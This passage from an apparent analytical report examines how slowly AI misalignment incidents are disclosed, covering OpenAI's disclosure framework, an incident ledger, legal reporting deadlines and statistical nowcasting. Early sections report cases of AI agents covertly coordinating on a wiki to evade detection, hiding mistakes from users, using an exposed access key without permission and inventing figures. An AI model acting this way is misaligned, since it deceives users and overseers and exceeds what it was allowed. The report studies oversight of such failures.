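The last step, entry in a database, introduced errors into the dates. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* correctly dates the case to 24 May 2026 and attaches three reports to it, but the OECD's monitor has two entries for the case, both with the wrong start date. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A language model wrote both summaries. The reporting delay calculated from these entries would be more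 than three years or more than two years, when the true figure is 103 days. The monitor's four-day window for grouping articles does not explain the duplication, because both entries are dated 4 September 2026.

### Disclosure in batches

OpenAI promised clearer rules after the wiki report and published them on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

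| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Slow track | Complex, or may require notifying a third party | No fixed date |

For slow-track cases that affect a third party, the company intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", as Tom's Hardware reports.

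The framework replaces OpenAI's habit of disclosing failures in batches. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company's admission that it had "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report", or had added them to the system card of a new model. Batching delays disclosure even when staff work promptly. If a company publishes every 180 days and discovers failures at a steady rate, the average delay between discovery and publication is 90 days. For a failure discovered the day after a batch is published, the delay is almost the full 180 days.

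OpenAI released the framework together with a batch of six reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered most of the cases:

- 9 August, or 38 days before publication, for a research model that inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries of a task.
- 9 July, or 69 days before, for models that used such summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user.
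- 25 May, or 114 days before, for at least three cases, including a model that used somebody's exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find.

The failures themselves happened earlier. In another of the cases from 25 May, a model had the right answer to a question about lakes but uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a very similar case from October 2025, probably the same one. If so, the failure was discovered about seven months after it happened and published almost four months after that.

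The targets of 6 and 12 business days would have shortened only those last four months, to about a week or two and a half weeks. They start only once somebody has found the behaviour and flagged it. Cases with outside victims may have no fixed date. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's view that the Hugging Face attack would have belonged on the slow track. The slow track would also explain why the six reports did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days earlier. There are good reasons to coordinate with a victim before publishing, but the framework gives the weakest assurance of prompt publication in the cases where outsiders have the most at stake.

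Publishing reports in batches also distorts counts. A chart of OpenAI's disclosures by publication date would show six cases on 16 September, although the failures were spread over most of a year. OpenAI warns against using the six cases to measure how often its models misbehave. They also provide less information about delays than six independent observations would, because a single decision set the publication date for all of them.

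In the running example, the developer might find all 300 failures within a week and still hold the report for a half-yearly batch. F(t) for the public record would stay at zero until publication day and then jump to 1. Until then, the public record would be empty however many failures there had been, so outsiders could infer nothing from it.

### Fifty-nine incidents in a vendor's ledger

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed cases months afterwards. Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger listed 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* In each one, an agent took a harmful action that its operator had not intended. The incidents date from July 2025 to September 2026.

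In the ledger, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, and the median from discovery to disclosure was 20 days. Of the 43 incidents with usable dates, 19 took more than 100 days. A security control caught 11 of the 59 incidents.

Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits if agents look dangerous and existing controls look weak. This conflict of interest matters more for judgements, such as whether a control "caught" an incident, than for the delays, which anyone can check against public statements. The figure of 11 in 59 also excludes incidents that a control stopped early and nobody published.

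It is tempting to subtract 20 from 70 and conclude that discovery typically takes 50 days. Medians don't subtract like that. Take three invented incidents:

| Incident | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Median | 10 | 20 | 70 |

The medians for disclosure and for the total match the ledger's, but the median time to discovery is 10 days. The real figure could be well above or below 50 days, and calculating it requires the dates of each incident. The ledger's two medians may also cover different sets of incidents, since a company can reveal when an agent acted without revealing when anyone noticed.

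The 70-day figure probably understates the typical delay. An incident from 1 September could be in the ledger by 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days, so the ledger's most recent cases are those that were disclosed quickly. Statistical methods can correct for this, given enough dated reports. The ledger also omits incidents that are never disclosed, but these lower c and do not affect F(t).

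Suppose that half of the eventual records exist after 70 days. At a capture probability of 1%, the running example would have 1.5 of its 3 expected records. The chance of having no records on day 70 would be 22%, and the detection limit would be 600 failures instead of 300. By day 100, 24 of the ledger's 43 dated incidents were public, which would put the limit at about 540. The record of a three-day fault would thus still be quite incomplete three months after the fault ended. These figures use reporting delays from agent incidents that made the news, and a batch of wrong chatbot answers might well take longer to be reported.

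Disclosures often lack the details needed for counting. IT Brew reports that only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version. Without the version, an outsider cannot work out how long the faulty model was in use and may be unable to tell whether two disclosures describe the same fault.

Security professionals disagree more about what reporting time would be reasonable than about whether 70 days is too long. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He also said that the right time depends on the type of incident and how long a company needs to close the weakness. A fixed deadline therefore suits notifying victims better than publishing a report. Victims of a breach can use a partial warning the same day, while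 a public report of an open weakness also helps attackers.

### When the legal clocks start

Laws and codes set deadlines for notifying authorities. The main deadlines differ in length, but all of them run from when somebody learns of the incident.

| Rule | Longest time allowed | Clock starts when | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware | With the duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
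| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 15 days for serious harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The provider becomes aware | Since August 2025, for signatories |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | From January 2027 |

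Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before then. Once it applies, a provider will have to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and always within the number of days in the table. The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill it in later, so uncertainty about the facts is not a good reason to wait.

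The code of practice covers models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed it, which weakens the company's claim that no clear standard for reporting misalignment existed. But the code's deadlines apply to serious incidents, and thousands of posts on a dormant wiki may not count as one.

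Companies have some room to interpret when they became "aware" of an incident. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply with the Californian and European rules, staff first assess whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate its cause and extent and analyse whether the law requires a report. A company might date its awareness from the first alert or from the end of that assessment, and the difference could easily exceed 72 hours.

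Even a strict reading has little effect on the first part of the delay. The longest delay that complies with a deadline is

longest lawful delay = time to discovery + legal limit

The table shows the effect of each limit on the Medicare breach, assuming that OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August and that every limit applied. Nobody came to harm, so the narrower rules probably did not cover the breach.

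| Legal limit after awareness | Last day to report | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 55 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |

Shortening the limit from 15 days to 24 hours would have brought the report forward by two weeks, but no limit of this kind could have brought it forward to July. If OpenAI had not searched its logs after the Hugging Face attack, the reporting period would never have started, and the company would not have missed a deadline even if it had never filed a report.

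A company that monitors carefully takes on more legal deadlines than one that does not, which gives developers a mild but perverse incentive to monitor less closely. OpenAI did look for failures despite this incentive, and is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

California's rule for self-driving cars avoids the problem because its 10-day deadline runs from the collision, which a company can hardly miss. A developer cannot report a wrong answer or a stray agent that nobody has noticed, so the equivalent for other AI systems would be a duty to search. If a developer had to review its logs every 30 days and report within 15 days of finding something, any failure it recognised in the review would reach the authority within about 45 days of happening, but there would still be no time limit for failures it missed.

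### Reports that the public does not see

A developer can meet a deadline for notifying an authority without the incident entering a public database. Under SB 53, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and their reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregate data. An incident from January might first appear a year or more later, as part of a total that no editor could match to a particular event. For readers of the AI Incident Database, a confidential report alone therefore leaves c at zero.

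Telling one authority about an incident also doesn't inform the others. Fortune (2026) reported that after the wiki report, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. His question doesn't establish that it had, but he could not settle the matter from public records.

Notices to victims can stay private as well. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Manifold's ledger held 59 incidents from all companies. One incident can affect many organisations, so the two numbers don't show how many cases are missing, but a large share of those notices may never have led to a public entry.

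The detailed history of the Medicare breach became public only because Fatima Payman, an Australian senator, asked for the documents. The government released them on 23 November, 157 days after the breach. They show that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. Without that date, outsiders could not have worked out how much of the 83 days went to discovery and how much to what came after.

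## Estimating recent failures from incomplete reports

Reports take weeks or months to arrive, so the newest part of an incident record is always the least complete. Monthly incident counts therefore tend to drop in the most recent months, even when failures have not become less frequent.

Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) shows how easily a reader can mistake low recent counts for good news. The privacy software company used a copy of the AIID from 16 January 2024. It counted 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023, 33 in the second, 14 in the third and 22 in the fourth, and concluded that companies seemed to be starting to prevent incidents.

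But the year had ended only 16 days earlier, and some incidents are recorded months or years after they happen. The AI Incident Database's (2024) round-up for February 2024 lists new entries for a Waymo collision in December 2023, the Air Canada chatbot's error of November 2022 and a fatal Tesla crash in May 2022. The AI Incident Database (2025) also took more than a year to add the case of a Dutch motorist who was fined in October 2023 because of an AI camera's mistake. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the counts for past years keep changing.

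Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the previous year, which implies about 149 for 2023. Surfshark had counted 121 for 2023 (its quarters add up to 123), so roughly 27 incidents were reported late. Even if all of them belonged to the second half of the year, that half would have about 63 incidents, compared with 87 in the first. Late reports could explain at most about half of the fall between the two halves. The rest may reflect fewer failures or less attention to them.

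Nowcasting uses the reports received so far to estimate how many events have already happened. Epidemiologists use it to estimate recent infections before all the test results are in. They adapted it from insurance, where actuaries have to set money aside for past accidents that nobody has claimed for yet.

### The reporting triangle

Suppose it is the end of June, and a database has received the following reports of one kind of incident. No report takes longer than three months to arrive.

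| Month of failure | Reported the same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 21 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| February | 18 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 38 |
| March | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 41 |
| April | 20 | 9 | 7 | – | 36 |
| May | 21 | 9 | – | – | 30 |
| June | 19 | – | – | – | 19 |

The dashes mark reports that cannot have arrived yet, so the apparent halving of incidents since March in the totals on the right may not be real. Statisticians call the filled cells a reporting triangle, although here there are also a few complete rows on top. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the task as turning the triangle into a square by estimating the missing counts, and does this for mpox cases, which showed the same apparent recent decline.

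The simplest way to fill the gaps is the actuaries' chain ladder, which works out how much a month's total usually grows with each month of waiting:

1. From January to May, 100 reports came in the same month and 50 came one month later, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5.
2. From January to April, the first two columns hold 120 reports and the third holds 24, a factor of 1.2.
3. From January to March, the first three columns hold 108 and the last holds 12, a factor of 1.11.

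Multiplied together, the factors come to 2. Same-month reports are therefore half of the eventual total, and completeness, F(t), is 50% at the end of the month of failure. It is 75% a month later (1.5 / 2) and 90% after two months. The estimate for each month is then

eventual reports = reports so far / F(t)

| Month | Reports so far | F(t) | Estimated eventual reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 36 | 90% | 40 |
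| May | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| June | 19 | 50% | 38 |

The estimates no longer show a decline. But June's estimate depends on 19 reports, and that number could easily have been 15 or 24 by chance. If each report independently had a 50% chance of arriving by now, a 95% interval for June's eventual total runs from about 28 to 53. In the running example, a three-day fault eventually adds 3 records to the month at a capture probability of 1%, which would be too few to detect in a range that wide.

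In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) base their intervals on the errors of past estimates. They rerun the calculation using only the data available on past dates, compare each estimate with the reports that later arrived, and use the size of the errors to set the current interval. On German COVID-19 hospital admissions, 96% of the final counts fell within the 95% intervals, and the estimates were consistently less biased than the raw counts. An AI incident database can support this method only if it keeps the date on which each report arrived. Most published charts use tables of incidents by date of failure, which omit the reporting delays the method needs.

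### Why a plain average delay is too short

Averaging the delays of all the reports received so far would be simpler, but it gives a lower figure. In the example, the average delay is 0.65 months across all 205 reports and 0.85 months in the three complete rows.

The plain average delay is too short because of right truncation. At the end of June, the data include a June failure only if somebody reported it within the month, so June adds 19 quick reports to the average and no slow ones. Truncation also makes same-month reports look like 58% of the total (119 of 205), when the chain ladder estimate is 50%. Dividing June's 19 reports by 58% would give an estimate of 33 incidents instead of 38 and falsely suggest a decline.

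This problem is worse if failures are becoming more common, because a larger share of the data is then recent, and recent data does not yet include failures that take a long time to be reported.

One remedy is to use only complete rows, but this discards the newest information about delays. When Johnson and colleagues tried it on the German data, their estimation errors grew by about 4% overall. The chain ladder can also use incomplete rows, because at each step it compares only the months for which both columns are complete.

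### A delay curve for autonomous-vehicle incidents

The AIID has far too few incidents of most kinds to fill a triangle like this. Abraham and colleagues had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents over 128 months, so instead of estimating each column separately they fitted a smooth curve. They chose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows the familiar bell curve, because it fitted better than two common alternatives. The curve has a centre μ of 2.84 and a spread σ of 2.59, and completeness follows from

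F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If t is in days, the median delay is e^2.84, or 17 days. The spread is enormous. One σ in either direction multiplies or divides the delay by 13, so the middle two-thirds of delays run from about a day to seven and a half months.

| Time since the failure | Completeness, F(t) | Multiply the count so far by |
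|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 59% | 1.71 |
| 90 days | 74% | 1.35 |
| 180 days | 82% | 1.22 |
| 1 year | 88% | 1.13 |
| 5 years | 96% | 1.04 |

Half of the reports arrive in under three weeks and three quarters by about day 100, but the last tenth take more than a year. For comparison, British laboratories report most norovirus tests within seven days.

Suppose that four reports exist 30 days after a fault. The estimated eventual total is 4 / 0.59, or about seven. A 95% interval, calculated the same way as June's, runs from 4 to 13. There is a 7% chance that all the reports are already in, and about the same chance that more than seven are still to come. The interval treats the 59% as exact, so one that allowed for error in that figure would be wider.

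If the running example's reports followed this curve, 1.8 of its 3 expected records would exist after 30 days. The chance of having no records would be 17%, and the detection limit would be about 510 failures instead of 300.

### What the curve measures

These figures depend on three things that the paper leaves unclear. The first is the unit of μ, which is missing from the paper's list of parameters. It is most likely days, because Abraham and colleagues report a mean delay of 170 days. It cannot be months, because the median would then be 17 months, about three times the mean, and a distribution with a long tail of slow reports has a mean above its median. Even in days, the curve fits the reported mean only loosely. Abraham and colleagues excluded delays of more than five years, and with that cut-off the curve implies a mean of about 110 days, not 170.

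The estimate also depends on whether delay is measured to the first report of an incident or to every article about it. The procedure subtracts the incident's date from the report's date, and the 75 incidents have 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each, so the curve probably describes articles. A fatal crash attracts articles for years, about the inquiry, the trial and later crashes, and each counts as a long delay even though the incident became public on the first day. If so, completeness after 30 days would be well above 59% for incidents, and dividing by 59% would overcorrect. The seven eventual reports in the example might all be about a single incident.

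Abraham and colleagues adjust only the last six months of the series, because 95% of observed delays are shorter than that. The fitted curve leaves 18% of reports outstanding at six months and does not reach 95% until about three years and four months. If the curve is right, the correction stops much too early. It also creates a step in the series, because it multiplies the figure for a month just inside the window by about 1.2 and leaves the month before it unchanged, so a flat series would appear to rise.

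The window and the curve are very unlikely to describe the same delays. With a median of 17 days, 95% of delays under six months and none above five years, the mean could reach 170 days only if nearly every delay were as long as those limits allow. The mismatch may arise because the window is based on first reports and the mean on all articles.

Epidemiologists use the 95% rule. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) mentions it as a guide to the longest delay a model should cover, but says the choice should ultimately come from knowledge of the reporting system. Observed delays are themselves right-truncated, so their 95th percentile is too low when the series is young or growing.

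Analysts also have to decide how to treat reports that take longer than the chosen maximum delay. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* counts them as if they had arrived exactly at the maximum. *Generative Bayesian modeling* advises dropping them, since moving them can bring back the truncation bias. If they are dropped, however, the estimate covers only the failures that somebody will report within the maximum delay.

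The correction also depends on the age of the data. Abraham and colleagues describe their copy of the AIID as of 13 October 2025, but the vehicle series ends in February. If the series came from that copy, February's incidents were more than seven months old and their count was about 84% complete. That count would need to be multiplied by about 1.2, whereas the count for a month that has just ended would need to be multiplied by more than 2. The difference matters because the paper places autonomous vehicles in "rapid expansion" based on a corrected count of four incidents for February 2025. If the correction treated February as having just ended, about two recorded incidents would have been enough to produce that count.

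### When nothing has arrived yet

Dividing a count of zero by F(t) gives zero, however recent the failures were. In a series like the vehicle incidents, where 57% of months have no reports, the correction therefore leaves most of the recent months at zero, which is where readers most need it, and raises the counts only for the few that already have a report.

The documentation of baselinenowcast, the software that Johnson and colleagues built, gives a Bayesian answer. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible total is before any report arrives, and updates it with the reports received. The prior here is flat: totals of 0, 1, 2 and so on are all equally plausible. Each eventual report has the same, independent chance F of having arrived by now. With y reports so far, the expected total is then

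eventual reports = (y + 1 − F) / F

For y = 0 and F = 59%, the formula gives 0.7, while simple division gives zero. The true total has a 59% chance of being zero, a 24% chance of being one, and a 17% chance of being two or more. With four reports, the formula gives 7.5, a little above the 6.8 from simple division. With hundreds of reports, the two results are practically the same.

The flat prior is convenient but odd, because it treats a thousand vehicle incidents in a month as equally likely as none. If a forecaster instead assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution with the long-run average of 0.59 a month, the expected number still unreported after 30 days is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.24, regardless of how many have already been reported.

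| Reports after 30 days | Simple division | Flat prior | Poisson with the usual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 4.24 |

With so few reports, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The Poisson version is better for an ordinary month because it uses ten years of experience. But it assumes that the underlying rate has not changed, which makes it worse for a month with a new fault. Someone looking for a fault wants to know whether that rate has changed.

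Fuller Bayesian models estimate the rate and the delays together. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* combines a model for the expected number of cases each day with a model for the chance of each delay. NFIDD's *Nowcasting with an unknown reporting delay* works through an example of this approach. Each cell of the triangle has a Poisson count whose mean is the expected number of cases that day times the share of reports with that delay. The expected number follows a random walk, moving up or down from the previous day's value. The delay shares have a prior, which the modeller is supposed to base on knowledge of the reporting system. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) replaces the Poisson with a negative binomial, which allows for clustered reports, and fills the empty cells by simulating them many times.

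In such a model, an empty June borrows from May. That is reasonable for an epidemic, since people infected this week infect others next week and the numbers can't jump far. A software fault has no such inertia. It can start with one update and end with another three days later, and a model that expects gradual change will tend to read its few early reports as noise. The smoothing that rescues the estimate for a quiet month thus makes a short-lived fault harder to see. (An upper bound on the failure rate needs no smoothing, but it answers a different question.)

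### When delays change

All of these methods assume that recent reporting delays still apply. Suppose the database in the first example gets more editors in June, so that 75% of reports arrive in the same month as the incident instead of 50%. If the true number of incidents stays at 40, there are 30 reports by the end of June. Dividing by the old 50% gives an estimate of 60, an apparent 50% increase caused entirely by faster reporting. If a backlog instead cut same-month reporting to 25%, there would be 10 reports and the estimate would be 20.

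Changes on this scale are likely for AI incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline starts in January 2027, and OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within days instead of saving them for a batch. Batches also make a model's intervals too narrow if it treats six cases published together as six independent delays.

Reporting delays for deepfake incidents appear to have shortened. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents from before 2019 often entered the record years afterwards, while those since 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. Right truncation must explain some of this drop, because data that ended in autumn 2025 could not include an incident from that summer that was reported years later. But truncation alone probably would not have brought the median down to one day.

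The model can also use only recent data. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* estimates reporting delays from a recent window, so that they reflect current practice. A shorter window follows changes faster but contains fewer reports. On the German data, Johnson and colleagues' errors rose by 8% when they halved the amount of past data and fell by 6% when they doubled it. *Generative Bayesian modeling* lets the delays drift from week to week. This drift can be estimated from hospitals' thousands of cases, but not from one vehicle incident every seven weeks.

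The standard models of this family multiply one number for the week by another for the delay. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), a paper on COVID-19 deaths, points out that this works only when every week has the same pattern of delays, and proposes a more flexible model for when the pattern varies. More flexible models need more data, though, and AI incident databases are short of it.

A delay curve borrowed from a larger group can produce large errors when a record is sparse. Johnson and colleagues tested this by applying delays from all German age groups to each group separately. For children under five, who had the fewest admissions and the shortest delays, the errors more than doubled, mostly through overestimates. Reporting delays differ much more between types of AI incident than between those age groups. Within four months, 98% of the post-2021 deepfake incidents were in the record,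 compared with 78% of vehicle reports on the log-normal curve. No one has published a delay curve for spoiled chatbot answers, and neither of these two is much use for estimating it.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues cap the corrected count for the newest month at five times the recorded count. The cap prevents one early report from producing a very large estimate, but the estimate will be too low if fewer than a fifth of the reports have arrived.

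### Failures that nobody will report

F(t) reaches 100% when the last report arrives, even if many failures are never reported. A nowcast therefore estimates the eventual size of the record. Estimating the number of failures also requires dividing by the capture probability c, which cannot be estimated from a reporting triangle. For the same reason, correcting for delay could not have brought the AIID's vehicle series into line with California's collision reports.

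Mengesha and colleagues consider the count in an incident database a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. A nowcast is less reliable as a lower bound because it can turn out too high, so a chart should show the four reports received separately from the estimate of seven. *Scheming in the wild*, which collected data from social media partly because databases are slow, notes that entries can take months to appear. Waiting or modeling the delays well corrects for this, but a failure that was never newsworthy will still be missing after five years.

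## What a record with no reports shows

When a record is empty, a nowcast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior. An analyst can instead calculate, without a prior, the highest failure rate at which an empty record would still be reasonably likely, and treat every lower rate as possible.

### The rule of three

Doctors use this calculation when a treatment has not yet harmed anybody. Suppose that each of n patients independently has a chance p of a bad reaction. The chance that none of them has one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p worth considering:

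(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × p ≈ 3.0

p ≈ 3 / n

Taking logarithms gives the second line, since ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If p were larger than 3 / n, a record with no reports would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call 3 / n the upper 95% confidence bound. This does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3 / n, because that claim would require a prior for p.

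In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They restricted it to series of more than 30 patients. At 10 patients the rule gives 30% and the exact answer is 26%, but at 30 it gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication therefore cannot rule out a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

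*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand used in 1983. Radiologists have long injected patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. They have given a new agent to 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3 / 167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. The bound would fall to the old agent's 0.15% only after 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

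### Allowing for missing and late reports

In a trial, somebody checks on every patient. Most AI failures have no such observer, so the chance of an empty record also depends on the capture probability c and the completeness F. From the first section, it is e^(−λ × E × c × F). Setting it to 5% gives the rule of three for an incomplete record:

upper bound on λ ≈ 3 / (E × c × F)

Suppose the assistant in the running example handles 1 billion conversations over 100 days and no failure appears in any database.

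| Capture probability c | Completeness F | Highest failure rate compatible with silence | Failures that allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3 per billion | 3 |
| 1% | 100% | 300 per billion | 300 |
| 1% | 59% | about 510 per billion | about 510 |
| 0.1% | 59% | about 5,100 per billion | about 5,100 |

The last column is 3 / (c × F), whatever the exposure, which is the detection limit from the first section.

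When the conversations differ in age, F has to be an average across them. If half of the billion took place a year ago and half 30 days ago, the vehicle delay curve from the previous section gives completeness of 88% for the older half and 59% for the newer half. F is then 73.5%, and at c = 1% the bound is about 410 failures.

A first report raises the bound by just over half, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. With a second report, it becomes 6.3. At c = 1%, the upper bound on the number of failures rises from 300 to 470 and then to 630. A company with no reports and a rival with one may therefore have very similar failure rates.

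The bound also applies only to the average rate over the whole period, so a long record with no reports is good evidence against a persistent fault but poor evidence against a brief one. At c = 1% and F = 1, 100 days without a report exclude a steady failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which would have produced 10,000 failures. They do not exclude three days at that rate, which would have produced only 300. For any single day of 10 million conversations, the bound is 1 in 33,000, however many days without a report come before or after it.

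### Why silence cannot fix the failure rate by itself

All of these bounds start from an assumed c. An empty record can't supply one, because λ and c enter the formula only as a product. Here are three very different situations, each with 1 billion conversations and a complete record:

| Failures | Capture probability c | Expected records | Chance of an empty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
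| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 37% |

An empty record is equally likely in all three, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Statisticians say that λ and c are not separately identifiable. The silence limits only their product:

λ × c ≤ 3 / (E × F)

With no reports from the billion conversations, the product of the failure rate λ and the capture probability c is at most 3 per billion. If nothing is known about c, λ could still be as high as 100%, because at a capture probability of 3 in a billion, the record could be empty even if every conversation had failed. Ten times as much traffic would make the bound on the product ten times tighter but still wouldn't limit the failure rate.

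Abraham and colleagues build this into their phases of AI incidents. Their first phase, "No Evidenced Occurrence", covers harms that no report describes, and they attribute the gap to limits in detection and reporting rather than to a guaranteed absence of harm. Another phase, "Rare Occurrence", covers harms that have happened a few times, at very low rates relative to use. An analyst who moved a harm from "No Evidenced Occurrence" to "Rare Occurrence" because its record was empty would be claiming to know c.

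If c is between 0.1% and 10%, a record with no reports is compatible with at most 3,000 failures if c is 0.1% and at most 30 if c is 10%. Only the bound of 3,000 is safe to quote, because c could be as low as 0.1%. Narrowing the range requires information from outside the record, such as a second list of the same failures.

### How far silence should lower a belief

Bayes' theorem can give the probability of a particular fault, which an upper bound does not, but it requires an estimate of how likely the fault seemed beforehand.

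Suppose that an engineer has read the release notes and thinks there is a 20% chance that the 300-failure fault occurred. Thirty days later, no database has a record of it. On the vehicle curve, 59% of any eventual records should have arrived by then, so the fault would have produced 300 × c × 0.59 records on average. Let S be the chance of silence if the fault did occur. If it did not occur, silence is certain, assuming that nobody files a false report. Then

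belief after silence = (0.2 × S) / (0.2 × S + 0.8)

| Capture probability c | Chance of silence if the fault occurred (S) | Belief after 30 silent days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 in 100 million | practically zero |
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 19.7% |

After a month without reports, the engineer can nearly dismiss the fault if c = 1%, but the engineer's belief in it has hardly changed if c = 0.1%. Waiting for the slow reports helps a little. Once F reaches 100%, the belief falls to 1.2% for c = 1% and to 16% for c = 0.1%.

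*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) describes a program's testability as the probability that it will fail under test if it contains at least one fault. When testability is low, a test run without failures is little evidence that the program has no faults. The equivalent of testability in the table is 1 − S.

The engineer is unlikely to know c precisely. Suppose that 0.1% and 1% seem equally plausible. If the fault occurred, the chance of no reports is then the average of 84% and 17%, or 50%, and the engineer's belief that it occurred falls from 20% to 11%. Using the average capture probability, 0.55%, would give 9%, which makes the lack of reports seem more reassuring than it is. If the fault did occur, the lack of reports also raises the chance that c was only 0.1% from 50% to 83%.

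#### The choice of prior

Estimating a rate, unlike judging one specific fault, requires a prior over every possible rate. Analysts often choose a "noninformative" prior, which is supposed to let the data determine the conclusion, but with no events there are hardly any data to do so. Winkler and colleagues show how the estimate for the contrast agent changes with the prior, using the same 167 patients each time.

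| Prior for the new agent's risk | Upper 95% limit after no reactions |
|---|---|
| All risks from 0 to 100% equally plausible | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard noninformative choice | about 1.1% |
| Average of 0.15%, with a 95% chance of being below 0.75% | 0.11% |

Other noninformative priors can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. The usual ones also put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on existing knowledge, as in the last row. That prior carries about as much information as data from 28 patients, yet it lowers the limit to a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

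That works for contrast agents because the old agent has a long history. But the failure rate of a new AI model's predecessor usually comes from the same incomplete records, so a prior based on it may just count the earlier lack of reports twice.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's bound as the false-positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With an informed prior, the estimated false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000 and her chance was about 5%. The bound had overstated the false-positive rate and therefore understated her chance of having the disorder. A developer would make the same mistake by using the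 rule of three to estimate the false-alarm rate of a monitor that had never raised a false alarm. The first real alarm would then look less credible than it should.

### When a whole type of failure is hidden

All of this assumes that failures reach the record independently. But it may be that failures of a given type can all reach the record or are all kept out of it, as with the bank's confidentiality clause in the first section.

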